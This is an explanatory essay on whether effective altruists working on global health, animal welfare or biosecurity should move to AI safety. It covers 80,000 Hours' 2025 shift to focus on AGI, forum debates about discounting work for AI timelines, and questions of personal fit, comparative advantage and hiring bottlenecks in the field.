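# Should effective altruists working on other causes switch careers to AI safety?

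## How the question arose and what a career comparison involves

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to carry them out. Its members give away part of their income, or choose their jobs, based on comparisons that most charities avoid, such as whether a year spent fighting malaria does more good than a year spent improving the treatment of hens. They use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that someone could work on. Much of their debate takes place in public on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where members post essays and comments, often under usernames.

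Global health was an early favourite among effective altruists. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers, gives the reasoning in its 2026 career guide. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the best charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, while British and American government agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life at home. Animal welfare followed, because about a trillion animals die in factory farms each year and total philanthropic funding to fight factory farming is about $400 million. Others turned to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. This led some of them to biosecurity, the prevention and containment of pandemics, especially engineered ones.

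It led others to AI safety, which covers technical, policy and advocacy work to prevent very large harms from advanced AI. Those harms include people losing control of autonomous systems and dictators using AI to entrench themselves. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd recalls that 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, recommended work on AI risk long before ChatGPT.

### How one extra person's work compares across causes

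Members compare causes on three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how few people and how little money the problem already has. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, importance goes by the name of scale and tractability by that of solvability, and each factor has a definition that lets the three multiply:

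good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good that one more person does. For example, if 1,000 people work on an imaginary disease, a newcomer raises the effort by a thousandth. If doubling the effort would solve a tenth of the problem, the newcomer can expect to solve about a ten-thousandth of it. If ending the disease would save 100 million years of healthy life annually, the newcomer's share is 10,000 of those years. If 100,000 people were already working on the disease, the share would be 100 years.

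80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. Its staff are reasonably confident in a gap of four points (a hundredfold difference) and treat a gap of three or less as close.

These numbers are rough, and anyone can raise a cause's score by defining it narrowly. Malaria scores higher than global health because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Neglect counts in a problem's favour only when others ignore it for bad reasons. Comparing AI with malaria also requires deciding how many years of healthy life a given reduction in extinction risk is worth. 80,000 Hours decides this by judgement and calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. Its scores sometimes imply that one cause is 10,000 times better than another, which its own staff do not believe.

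Comparing jobs rather than causes also brings in a fourth factor, personal fit, which is how well a particular person would do a job compared with the others who might do it. 80,000 Hours suggests that readers ask whether they could become motivated to work on the problem and, if they are later in their careers, whether they have relevant expertise. On its scoring sheet, a potential world leader in a field gets four points for fit and someone with no relevant skills gets zero. Four points is again a factor of a hundred, enough to cancel a gap between causes that its staff would otherwise trust. Fit matters for an epidemiologist fifteen years into the job, who has career capital (skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later work more effective) in epidemiology and perhaps very little in AI safety.

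### The forum threads of 2023

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by spring 2023 posts about AI filled the forum. One exasperated user asked why almost every post on the front page was about AI safety, compared the posts to the plots of science-fiction films, and wanted to get back to helping children who were dying of diarrhoea and malaria. A moderator warned the user for rudeness and explained how to filter out the AI posts. Around the same time, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, turned to AI safety.

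In a more productive thread, someone asked what AI progress meant for causes other than AI risk, thinking mainly of research. Research done now loses some of its value if AI changes the world quickly, because the findings will stop applying, or if AI can automate research, because it can then redo the work.

William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, wrote the fullest answer. He had come to think explosive economic growth within 20 years much more likely than before, and he asked readers to imagine five centuries of technological challenges arriving in five years. In global health, he argued, this prospect favours saving lives over raising incomes. A child who survives might live far longer and better than anyone does today, whereas later growth would erase most of the income gains, so bed nets compare better with deworming than they did before. In animal welfare,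 he favoured changing the attitudes of politicians and AI company staff over work on cultivated meat, which he expected advanced AI to deliver soon anyway. A blunter reply was to count only the good an intervention does in the next five years, or to discount its benefits by 10% a year.

Both answers were about doing different work within one's field, without telling anyone to leave it. But in another thread, a newcomer to AI safety operations drew the starker conclusion that powerful AI would either kill everyone or solve the other problems, so nothing else seemed to matter, even for people who care mainly about the near term.

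By 2025, people on the forum were describing a community split into AI safety and everything else, and noting that many old members now described themselves simply as people who work on AI safety. That year MacAskill argued for a third option, in which the movement would take on a much wider set of problems raised by AI.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours announced on 20 March 2025 that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). The organisation's forum account posted the announcement with Niel Bowerman, its chief executive. Bowerman explained that the organisation internally used Google DeepMind's definition of AGI: a system that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults across a wide range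 of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The organisation published the news on its own site in April (80,000 Hours, 2025, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*).

AI had topped the organisation's list of problems since 2016, but the urgency was new. The organisation now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to have influence before laws and norms settled, and thought few people were taking that chance.

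Part of its evidence was a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website. The commenter David Mathers objected strongly, pointing out that a system could satisfy the forecast's question by passing some benchmarks, assembling a model car and imitating a person in conversation, without being able to replace a knowledge worker. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. According to his colleague Cody Fenwick, the forecast was about 2057 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later.

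The change considerably reduced 80,000 Hours' support for other causes. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and it expected to publish no new articles on them for the foreseeable future. Old articles would stay up but get less promotion. About 80% of podcast episodes would cover AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. The job board would still list jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but fewer of them, and it would rely more on automated selection and outside evaluators such as GiveWell. Advisers would still talk to people interested in animal welfare or other leading problems, but applicants who did not put AI first would face a higher bar.

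The scope was broader than the headline suggested. Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI go better rather than how much it was about AI, so a good deal of biosecurity and nuclear security work still qualified.

80,000 Hours and Bowerman also addressed readers who were considering the same move. They thought most of the very best career options now involved AI, but not that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on it. They told readers to weigh their own situation and fit, and to check whether their plans matched their AI timelines, meaning their estimates of when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive. They also told readers to consider aiming for earlier results, whatever their cause.

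### The dispute in the comments

In the most upvoted reply, a commenter called Rockwell agreed that the new direction was valuable but still wanted the old organisation to exist. Rockwell argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace an adviser that covered many causes and had thirteen years of refinement and trust behind it, and would have preferred a separate AI organisation under another name. Rockwell added that if transformative AI was five years off, nuclear and biosecurity specialists needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed in that date. Fenwick mostly agreed about the specialists. To Rockwell's other points, he answered that the resources in question were the staff and the website, and that the website did not reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was.

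80,000 Hours' shift towards AI created a more immediate problem for university organisers. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the group at the University of Chicago, had been sending students to 80,000 Hours for advice on every kind of EA career and expected to stop. Neel Nanda thought the shift was an improvement because, if the advice led towards AI anyway, students were better off knowing that.

NickLaing found the announcement tone deaf and thought it could feel like a "kick in the teeth" to people in global health and animal welfare who shared EA principles and doubted the value of AI safety work. Bowerman apologised, saying that he had come into the movement through global health himself and did not want anyone in those fields to feel bad about their work. But he maintained that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to recruit for EA. NickLaing replied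 that it recruited for EA regardless of its purpose. He was right, as *80,000 Hours review 2023 to mid 2025* (2025) cites the 2024 EA survey for the organisation's continuing influence on how people get involved. zdgroff, who works on AI full time, added that about 30% of self-identified members say they would not have joined a movement that neglected their top cause.

Romain Barbe's own history suggests that this might hurt AI safety too. He found EA through the general career advice and would have skipped a site about AI, but by 2024 he gave the largest share of his donations to AI work. One case proves little, but staff conceded the general point. Chana Messinger called the likely loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", though one worth taking.

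Two commenters stated the disagreement most clearly. Jakob Lohmar argued that the movement should have an adviser covering all causes, that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate, and that it should therefore remain one. Jason made the same argument for an adviser specialising in AI. If both arguments hold, he said, the choice depends on which gap would be worse to leave open for the next one to three years and which one someone else could fill more easily. Animal Advocacy Careers and a general adviser called Probably Good already existed. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement as a whole, wanted advice across causes to exist but told commenters that it lacked the staff to provide it. So the objectors had a fair case in the short run, but it was weaker over any period long enough for Probably Good to grow.

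Jason also made the point most relevant to people with established careers in other fields. He assumed that 80,000 Hours was considering where new people could contribute most, since AI safety would have many jobs to fill and some other fields would have few. That reasoning does not imply that people "already invested in other cause areas should shift focus", and they were not 80,000 Hours' main audience.

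Some critics raised concerns that weren't about other causes. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described young newcomer thought the pivot might be justified but was wary of how little say the community had had in it. Others complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the search for the best cause as finished. Koehler, who leads its web team, answered that people and organisations trying to do good have always had to choose some intermediate outcome to aim for.

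### Where 80,000 Hours stands in 2026

80,000 Hours (2026) has kept its focus on AI. In a strategy published in May, it ranks the dangers of advanced AI as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" and estimates that only a few thousand people work on them. It still describes itself as cause-neutral and says it would change course if it no longer believed these problems were the most pressing. In 2025, one commenter had asked it to commit publicly to returning to a broad focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030, but the strategy sets no such threshold.

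Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours has grown. Its *Half-year update* reports 50 staff and a new edition of the career guide with two added chapters on AI, and in May Koehler (2026) advertised eight more positions. In November its site still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems.

80,000 Hours' advice to individuals is still milder than its strategy. It tells readers that not everyone should work on its top problems, because returns diminish as more people work on them and because a job that fits someone better may let them do 100 times as much good, even on a less pressing problem. It refers people with other interests to Probably Good. It also explains which beliefs its ranking depends on. If it dropped its views on AGI, existential risk and future generations, factory farming and global health would rank higher, and if it also dropped its concern for animals,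 global health might come first. But a reader who cares only about people alive today, and who expects transformative AGI as soon as 2030, would plausibly still put AI and biological risks at the top.

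## Whether advanced AI makes other work pointless or only less important

Someone who campaigns for hens might hear two different arguments for switching to AI safety. The first, undercutting, is that advanced AI is about to make her campaign useless, because it will end factory farming, kill everyone, or change the world so much that her plans no longer apply. The second, outweighing, is that her campaign is as useful as ever but work on AI is worth more. She needs to know what will happen to hens to judge the first argument, and how much good she could do in AI safety to judge the second.

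In July 2025, Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, examined undercutting. They had heard the idea from potential funders and from people working on other causes who had begun to doubt their projects.

### How AI could undercut other work

Superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might eradicate malaria and close the factory farms. Clatterbuck and her co-author argue that even if this happened in five years, working on these problems now would be worthwhile for the five years of results. One commenter gave the example of bed nets, which last about three years. AI could hardly make a net bought today less useful unless it transformed malaria control within about four years. If the prospect of such AI were a reason not to work on other causes, it would also be a reason not to work on AI safety, because AI that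 could solve everything else could presumably solve that too.

Clatterbuck and her co-author mainly object that many problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence. A project may need a scientific advance, money, a change in habits and a change in the law, and AI most clearly helps with the science. HIV drugs, for example, are highly effective, but political changes in the US removed the funding and infrastructure that got them to patients. They cite an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. They also argue that AI will help the opponents of some causes. Meat companies will use it to defend factory farming, for instance, though work on malaria faces no such industry opposition.

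They also had some doubts about the science. In 2025 they thought AI was weaker at problems that required insight and had no clear measure of success, though they admitted that quite a few earlier predictions about what AI could not do had already proved false. The objection about politics doesn't depend on how good AI is at science.

Pessimists reach the same conclusion for a different reason. If misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours, will probably kill everyone, then nothing else seems to matter. Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that nuclear war would also wipe out most of what people are working on now, yet few think everyone should drop their work to prevent it. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. If he is right about AI, a malaria programme keeps its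 value in the other 90% of futures. Someone who puts the risk at 90% should reach a very different answer. The hundredfold difference between Ord's estimates is also a strong reason to work on AI rather than on nuclear weapons, but it makes other work less important rather than pointless.

The remaining argument is that AI will disrupt everything so thoroughly that present plans will be obsolete, so people should save their resources and wait. Clatterbuck and her co-author point out that some knowledge will last, such as whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer, and that a field that stops working loses its experts. Disruption would also spoil plans for AI safety. They also suggest that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hurt a project, the possible benefits and harms may cancel out. This is their weakest reply, because a pledge from a company that no longer exists does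 no good, and no equally likely benefit offsets that loss.

Finally, they doubt that the change will come as a single event. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, barbarism or a single world government. Older tools such as diplomacy and treaties still mattered after the atomic bomb, and may still matter after advanced AI.

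### Will AI end factory farming?

Much of the argument about factory farming concerns cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks. Clatterbuck and her co-author thought that even if AI found a cheap method, the industry would need years to build the plants. A commenter replied that investors could build many plants at once and might finish in a couple of years. Someone from the authors' side conceded that this was a weak part of their case and argued instead that governments may not allow cultivated meat and people may not want it.

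By March 2026 eight US states had passed permanent or temporary bans. That month Hannah McKay, also of Rethink Priorities, listed what would have to go right and gave illustrative odds for each step: 95% for AI solving the science, 85% for affordable manufacturing, 50% for faster regulators, 40% for political opposition easing and 70% for consumers accepting the product. McKay did not offer them as predictions. Multiplied together, they come to about 11%, but this treats the obstacles as independent, which they probably aren't. AI powerful enough to remake the economy might remove several at once, which would make the joint odds much better than 11%.

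Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* considers the nearer term, assuming that AGI does not arrive within five years. It finds that AI could help develop cell lines, the liquid that feeds them and larger tanks, and could help improve taste. It finds that AI is unlikely to get bans on cultivated meat lifted, and it leaves open whether AI could win over consumers. Conventional meat producers can use the same tools and have more data and capital.

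In *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* (2026), a forum member called Hazo makes a longer-term forecast that assumes transformative AI arrives and humans are still around. Hazo gives cultivated meat an 80% chance of becoming possible and then a 40% chance of supplying most meat, or 32% overall. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had put the chance of displacing factory farms at 70%, which would raise the overall figure to 56%. Hazo is more doubtful because AI would make ordinary meat cheap too. If a millionaire could eat meat from animals for $10 a year or cultivated meat for $10.25, the price difference wouldn't matter, and Hazo sees no evidence that people would prefer the cultivated kind. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* (Seth Ariel Green, 2025) reports a further concern from Lewis Bollard, who funds farm animal welfare work, that people might use technology to make farming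 ever more intensive.

In *The future will be weirder than that* (2026), Michael Dickens argues that such forecasts describe a world that will never exist. Either AI progress slows down, he thinks, or superintelligence brings digital minds and self-replicating space probes. He sees no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists, and no reason why the farm lobby of 2026 would still have any power. Some people in AI safety think along similar lines. One commenter on Hazo's post said that most people they talked to expected biological humans to end up as a minor force, like the Amish, even if things went well.

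So the disagreement is largely about whether humans will still be in control, and forecasts about cultivated meat can't settle that. The answer may matter less to the campaigner's work than she fears. On Bentham's Bulldog's odds, there is still a 44% chance that cultivated meat fails to end factory farming. Even if AI is certain to end it eventually, she can still help the hens who live before then.

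Bella's *TAI-driven clean meat won’t solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway* (2026) instead argues that the movement against factory farming should invest now and spend later. Bella gives AI a more than 20% chance of producing a technical plan for cultivated meat within 15 years. Such a plan would not end factory farming, but it might make work against it 2 to 10 times as cost-effective. If the chance is exactly 20%, later work would on average be 1.2 to 2.8 times as cost-effective, which is a modest gain given the chance that the money arrives too late to help anyone.

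### When AI outweighs other work

The main complaint in the comments on Clatterbuck's article was that it addressed the wrong argument. One commenter wrote that people favour AI mainly because they think it is a big deal, and that other work could keep all its value and still matter less than AI. The reply was that the authors had wanted a manageable question, and that AI can also make other work more valuable. If AI teaches people how to make biological weapons, restricting the ingredients becomes more important. If farms would use a particular AI technology to treat animals worse, so does banning it. The commenter doubted that this would make many projects look substantially better. The examples also favour certain new projects and give no reason to continue existing work unchanged.

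Another commenter worried that people would use the article to justify small changes to what they were already doing. The commenter feared they would ask whether AI had made their work useless, when they should ask whether they could do far more good elsewhere.

A third person suggested a milder claim, that AI removes perhaps 50 to 90% of the expected value of other work. The authors' side agreed that AI could substantially reduce the value of many projects but rejected applying a single percentage to all of them.

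Even if AI removes most of the value of someone's current work, she may still do more good by staying than by switching to AI safety. Suppose that, before accounting for this loss, a malaria researcher does five times as much good in malaria as she would in AI safety. If AI removes 50% of the value of her malaria work, staying is still 2.5 times as good as switching (5 × 0.5). At 70%, staying is 1.5 times as good, and at 80% the two options are equal. At 90%, staying is only half as good, so she should switch.

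If someone's malaria work would otherwise be twice as valuable as the AI safety work they could do, the two options break even when advanced AI cuts the expected value of the malaria work by 50%. Someone who could do ten times as much good in AI safety should switch even if advanced AI doesn't reduce the value of their current work. How much more good a person can do in one field than the other depends partly on personal fit.

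### Discounting work that AI may overtake

The percentage of a project's value that AI removes depends heavily on when its benefits arrive. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, an earlier forum post addressed to funders of global health and animal welfare, separates fast projects from slow ones. Pain relief is fast because it helps at once and then stops. Education and animal welfare laws are slow because most of their benefits come years later. If AGI were a year away and would cancel those later benefits, all the money should go to fast projects. One commenter said it was almost a parody for a funder convinced that AGI was imminent to spend everything on quick relief instead of trying to influence AGI. A reply said the idea would seem more palatable as AGI got closer.

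Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West applied similar reasoning to animal welfare in July 2025, after the advocacy group Anima International asked for advice. Both mostly think about AI, and they spent only two or three days on their review. They divide the future into a fairly normal era and a transformed one, and they count a project's effects in the transformed era as roughly zero unless there is a concrete reason to expect them to last. For example, McDonald's might not honour a pledge on cage-free eggs, or even exist, after the economy had been transformed.

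Vaintrob and West tried this on an existing analysis of Anima International's work in Poland. The analysis assumed that corporate pledges stay relevant for a median of 37 years. They drew an alternative curve that allowed for AI, and the median fell to 9 years. They called the curve oversimplified and did not strongly endorse it.

They also mention a simple discount of 10% a year. Without a discount, a pledge that helps a million hens a year for 37 years would provide 37 million hen-years of help. If the first year counts in full and each later year counts for 90% of the one before, the total is about 9.8 million, and two-thirds of it comes in the first ten years. If the hens have to wait five years for new barns and the pledge still ends in year 37, the discounted total drops to about 5.7 million.

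Some commenters thought this was too harsh. One listed six possible futures for 2050. McDonald's cage-free policy survived in three of them, and the commenter saw no reason to think those three less likely than the others. West pointed out that a rise of about 40% in egg prices had been enough for companies to feel justified in abandoning their pledges. Another commenter expected the full automation of remote work to take about 20 years and preferred a discount of 3%.

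The choice of rate depends mostly on one's AI timeline. Vaintrob and West thought that most things about the world would be different by about 2035, though they allowed some chance that the world would change no more between 2025 and 2050 than it did between 1990 and 2025. The commenter who preferred 3% agreed that Vaintrob and West's advice followed if their dates were right.

In practice, a discount favours some animal projects over others. Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (2025) compares how soon they help:

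- Stunning machines for fish or shrimp can work as soon as someone installs them.
- Persuading people to eat less beef may take 18 to 22 months to help any cattle, because farmers have already bred the animals.
- Cage-free barns can take months or years to build.
- Cultivated meat probably comes too late to matter if transformative AI is near.

One commenter on Vaintrob and West's review applied this to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives stunners to shrimp producers. The commenter had assumed that a donation buys ten years of benefits, starting about 19 months after the gift. Counting only the benefits within ten years of the gift would leave 84% of the project's estimated cost-effectiveness, and counting only those within five years would leave 34%.

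In March 2026 a forum user called Jo disputed that transformative AI settles the matter in favour of quick projects. Jo argued that few people put the chance of the world staying recognisable for ten years below 10%, so a long-term project can still win if it is more than five times as valuable as a short-term one. The principle is right, but the arithmetic is loose, because at exactly 10% the long-term project would have to be more than ten times as valuable. Jo's better point was that long-term projects already depend on funding, political stability and functioning institutions lasting for many years, and the small yearly chance of losing any of them adds up. Long-term projects should therefore be discounted even without AI, and AI increases the discount. Jo guessed that AI makes quick projects perhaps three or four times as valuable relative to medium-term ones, which leaves room for some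 slow projects. Wild animal welfare might deserve a little money just to keep the field alive.

### Planning for the worlds where AI changes little

Hazo suggested in the comments on the 2026 post that if nobody outside AI can affect a transformed world, perhaps everyone else should plan as though it won't arrive. Someone who co-wrote the animal welfare review replied that "you can work on AI", and gave the example of The Midas Project, which a former animal campaigner founded to bring corporate campaigning to AI safety. Jamie Harris's *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (2025) lists other options for advocates. In the same reply, the co-writer of the review accepted that AI may not be very transformative, at least not soon, and said it was reasonable to bet a career on that.

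Both positions can be right for different people. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI changes little, and that a campaigner's work would do 10 units of good in that case and none otherwise. Her expected total is 3. If she could do 5 units in AI safety in the other 70% of cases, her expected total there would be 3.5, so she should switch. If she could do only 4 units, the total would be 2.8 and she should stay. If she planned only for the case in which AI changes little, she would ignore the good she could do in AI safety and might wrongly conclude that staying is best.

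Dickens accepts that planning for a future without AGI has value, but he objects to plans that assume AI will revolutionise technology but leave regulation unchanged. He tentatively thinks the best thing animal advocates can do is campaign for a pause in AI development.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, questions whether people who think AGI is close would do the most good by acting as if it will arrive very soon, as they may assume. It compares the leverage of work in futures where AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good the same effort would do if a given future came about, regardless of how likely that future is.

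In the 2027 scenario, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI takeover is higher, so extra work can reduce that risk by more than in the 2035 scenario. But reducing the risk is worth more if the future it protects is better. One author estimates that the future would be about 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and the other estimates about 54%, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power. On the higher estimate, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there. Both authors stress that they could easily have favoured the 2027 scenario if they had made their estimates on a different day.

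Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly pass this test, and that funders should focus on a date closer to 2035. For work on making the future better if AI does not take over, it tentatively favours 2045. A malaria researcher who would need two years to retrain can't pass the test, because the end of 2027 is about a year away. If she moves to AI safety, she is betting that advanced AI will arrive late enough for her to become useful.

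## Neglectedness, personal fit and comparative advantage

A malaria researcher who can't spend two years retraining might still find a job in AI safety that uses what she already knows. In 2022 a forum member who had already moved into the field argued that nearly everyone could. Writing for longtermists, who think most of what matters morally lies in the far future, the forum member argued that AI would probably be either extremely good or extremely bad for that future. Nothing else would matter nearly as much, so AI would remain the best cause even after many more people had joined. The post treated poor fit as rarely a reason to stay out, because the field could use project managers, coaches, executive assistants, political operators, psychologists, novelists and people who made a lot of money. Its author thought that even most longtermists with a background in biology should work on AI,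 and in the comments put the share of all longtermists who should do so at 19 in 20.

The list shows that AI safety can use many skills, but not that anyone is hiring or that a biologist would do more good as an AI researcher's assistant than in a laboratory. One commenter thought that someone very well suited to preventing nuclear war might reduce existential risk more by doing that than by working on AI.

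Another 2022 post told students that it was fine not to go into AI. Its author ran EA events in San Francisco and kept meeting recent graduates who explained, when introducing themselves, why they were or weren't working on it. The author thought the movement needed people who understood farming, manufacturing and shipping, and worried that students were heading for burnout in a field where only a small minority would have a comparative advantage. A commenter disagreed, arguing that there are good reasons to work on AI safety and that anyone who doesn't should have a better reason not to.

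A possible better reason from the same discussion is that many people have over 400 times more traction on problems 400 times smaller. The arithmetic is right, since the extra traction cancels the difference in size. But personal fit alone is unlikely to make a 400-fold difference, since it counts for at most a factor of a hundred on 80,000 Hours' scoring sheet. The smaller problem would probably also have to be more neglected or more tractable.

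Advice about which AI job to take has also changed quickly. In 2022, when perhaps 100 to 200 people did technical AI safety research full time, a forum member urged early-career readers to try it for a few months. The member argued that if such research was more than ten times as valuable as policy work, adding 0.01% to it would do more good than adding 0.1% to policy. In May 2023 the member withdrew this conclusion, having come to see governance as more tractable and technical research as less so. The new advice was that most early-career people should try governance unless they had exceptional research talent or a very strong fit elsewhere. The member still recommended starting with the most important work and ruling it out only on good evidence of poor fit.

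Someone who had spent that year learning machine learning might reasonably have felt annoyed. A short trial limits how much time a person can lose this way. An appendix to the post suggested spending six hours on an open research problem, and reconsidering if they were among the worst hours of the week. A commenter modelled the effect of a longer delay, assuming a 5% yearly chance that AI makes further work moot and productivity that grows 30% a year up to a ceiling. In this model, a year's delay reduced a person's lifetime impact by 6.6%, so a year of training or exploring was worthwhile if it made later work about 7% better.

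### Cotra's case for moving from AI to biosecurity

In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2 October 2025), Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, thought that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. By generalists she meant people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done. She still considered AI far more important, putting its existential risk at about 20–30% and that from biology at about 1–3%. But she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. She thought such work was harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

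She thought the move would especially suit engineers, physical scientists, and people unhappy about how hard it is to tell whether AI work helps. She added that biology was not her field and that she was partly deferring to others on the size of the risk.

At the midpoints of her ranges, 25% for AI and 2% for biological risk, AI is 12.5 times as important. Biosecurity is therefore the better choice only if one person can remove more than 12.5 times as large a share of its risk. Suppose a generalist in AI safety would remove one part in 100,000 of the risk from AI, lowering total risk by 0.00025 percentage points. To match that, she would have to remove one part in 8,000 of the biological risk.

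Funding gives a rough idea of whether that is plausible. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, and $65 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 5.4. If an extra person's share of progress shrinks in proportion to the money already in a field, neglectedness favours biosecurity by a factor of 5.4, and biosecurity must also be about 2.3 times as tractable as AI safety to close the gap. That multiple falls to about 1.2 with Cotra's figures most favourable to biosecurity (20% and 3%) and rises to 5.6 with the least favourable (30% and 1%). One funder's budget is a crude measure of neglect, but a generalist's fit could easily make up these differences, while a gifted machine learning researcher would have much less reason to move.

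Eli Lifland asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes involving AI. Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to design worse pathogens but excluded a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to take over. Since biodefence would also help against such a takeover, she thought her comparison was somewhat too favourable to AI safety. She said the figures already allowed for short AI timelines.

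Lifland also objected that AI work could do more than prevent extinction, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize power or making a surviving civilisation better. Cotra agreed that this was a much stronger reason to choose AI, for people who felt moved by it and were suited to the work. But she said the vast bulk of generalists in AI were working on AI takeover and ordinary misuse, which she thought she could fairly compare with biosecurity. That answers Lifland's objection for people who would otherwise stay in their present jobs, but a generalist who is willing to change jobs could also move to one of the problems Lifland had in mind.

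David Thorstad doubted that biology posed much existential risk, and said he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they feared. Cotra's colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie replied with mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. This is the kind of scenario Thorstad asked for, but it doesn't establish a probability of 1–3%. If the true figure were 0.1%, AI would be 250 times as important as biological risk, and Cotra's case would fail.

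The same dispute had come up in the comments on the 2022 post for longtermists. Its author thought about 1,000 survivors would be enough for humanity to recover, which would make extinction by disease very unlikely. A commenter in a forecasting tournament put the chance of biological extinction by 2045 at substantially more than 1 in 10,000 but couldn't give reasons under the tournament's rules. Others pointed out that publishing a detailed scenario could help someone carry it out. This may be why Thorstad found people so reluctant to share details, which leaves outsiders with little to check.

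Still, other people who fund or follow this work agree with Cotra about generalists. In *JulianHazell's quick takes*, Julian Hazell felt quite confident that generalists should at least strongly consider biosecurity for their next job. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* reports that people in biosecurity say they have a clear plan and money, but too few entrepreneurial people to run big projects. The post suggests that the next three to five such people who are undecided should choose biosecurity, with or without a background in biology, which is a much smaller claim than a general call to leave AI.

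### Why health and animals are harder to compare

Cotra could divide one risk by another because both were probabilities of the same disaster. Comparing AI safety with global health or animal welfare also requires moral weights, which are judgments about how much one kind of benefit matters relative to another.

If a career in AI safety lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million, it would save 80 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. A health worker who would save 100 lives would do more good. If future generations count too, the AI safety career could be worth thousands of times more, and the health worker would have to save far more than 100 lives to match it.

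Comparing work on animals with work on human health raises a similar problem. Suppose a campaigner could either spare hens 100,000 hen-years in cages or take a health job that adds 1,000 years of healthy human life. The two jobs do equal good if a hen's year out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If it is worth a tenth, the campaign does ten times as much good as the health job, and if it is worth a thousandth, a tenth as much. Counting staff or money cannot settle which weight is right. Rethink Priorities was still preparing research for early 2026 to compare opportunities across these areas.

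### When the better candidate should stay

Someone who would do more good in AI safety than in their current job may still have reason to stay. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in global health or 12 in AI safety, while Ben would do 3 in global health or 9 in AI safety. Ana would do more good than Ben in either field, and both would do more good in AI safety than in global health.

If each field has one vacancy, Ana should stay in health. With Ben in AI, they do 10 + 9 = 19 units. If they swap, they do 12 + 3 = 15, because Ana gains 2 units and Ben loses 6. Ana has the better personal fit for the AI job, but her comparative advantage is in health. If AI safety has openings for both of them, Ana no longer displaces Ben, so both should work there, which raises the total to 21.

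### Is AI safety short of people, vacancies or money?

The problem for junior researchers is a shortage of vacancies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) collects published evidence on hiring up to late April 2026. Fellowships, which are temporary training posts, were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 technical researchers that year, and many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. A forum count from September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations. The count missed many people in universities, but a field of that size can't easily absorb about twice its own number in a year.

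John Teichman of MATS, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He concluded that organisations with the money to hire still turn people away because a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. They choose candidates who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Several interviewees expected AI to do more of the junior technical work within two to five years. In governance, employers most wanted people who had worked in government, because reading doesn't teach candidates how agencies and legislatures operate.

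Because supervisors are scarce, an experienced person who moves to AI safety can create a vacancy as well as fill one. This changes the calculation for Ana. Suppose an organisation can take on Ben only if Ana joins to supervise him. If she stays in health, Ben can't work in AI safety and the two of them do at most 13 units of good, compared with 21 if she moves.

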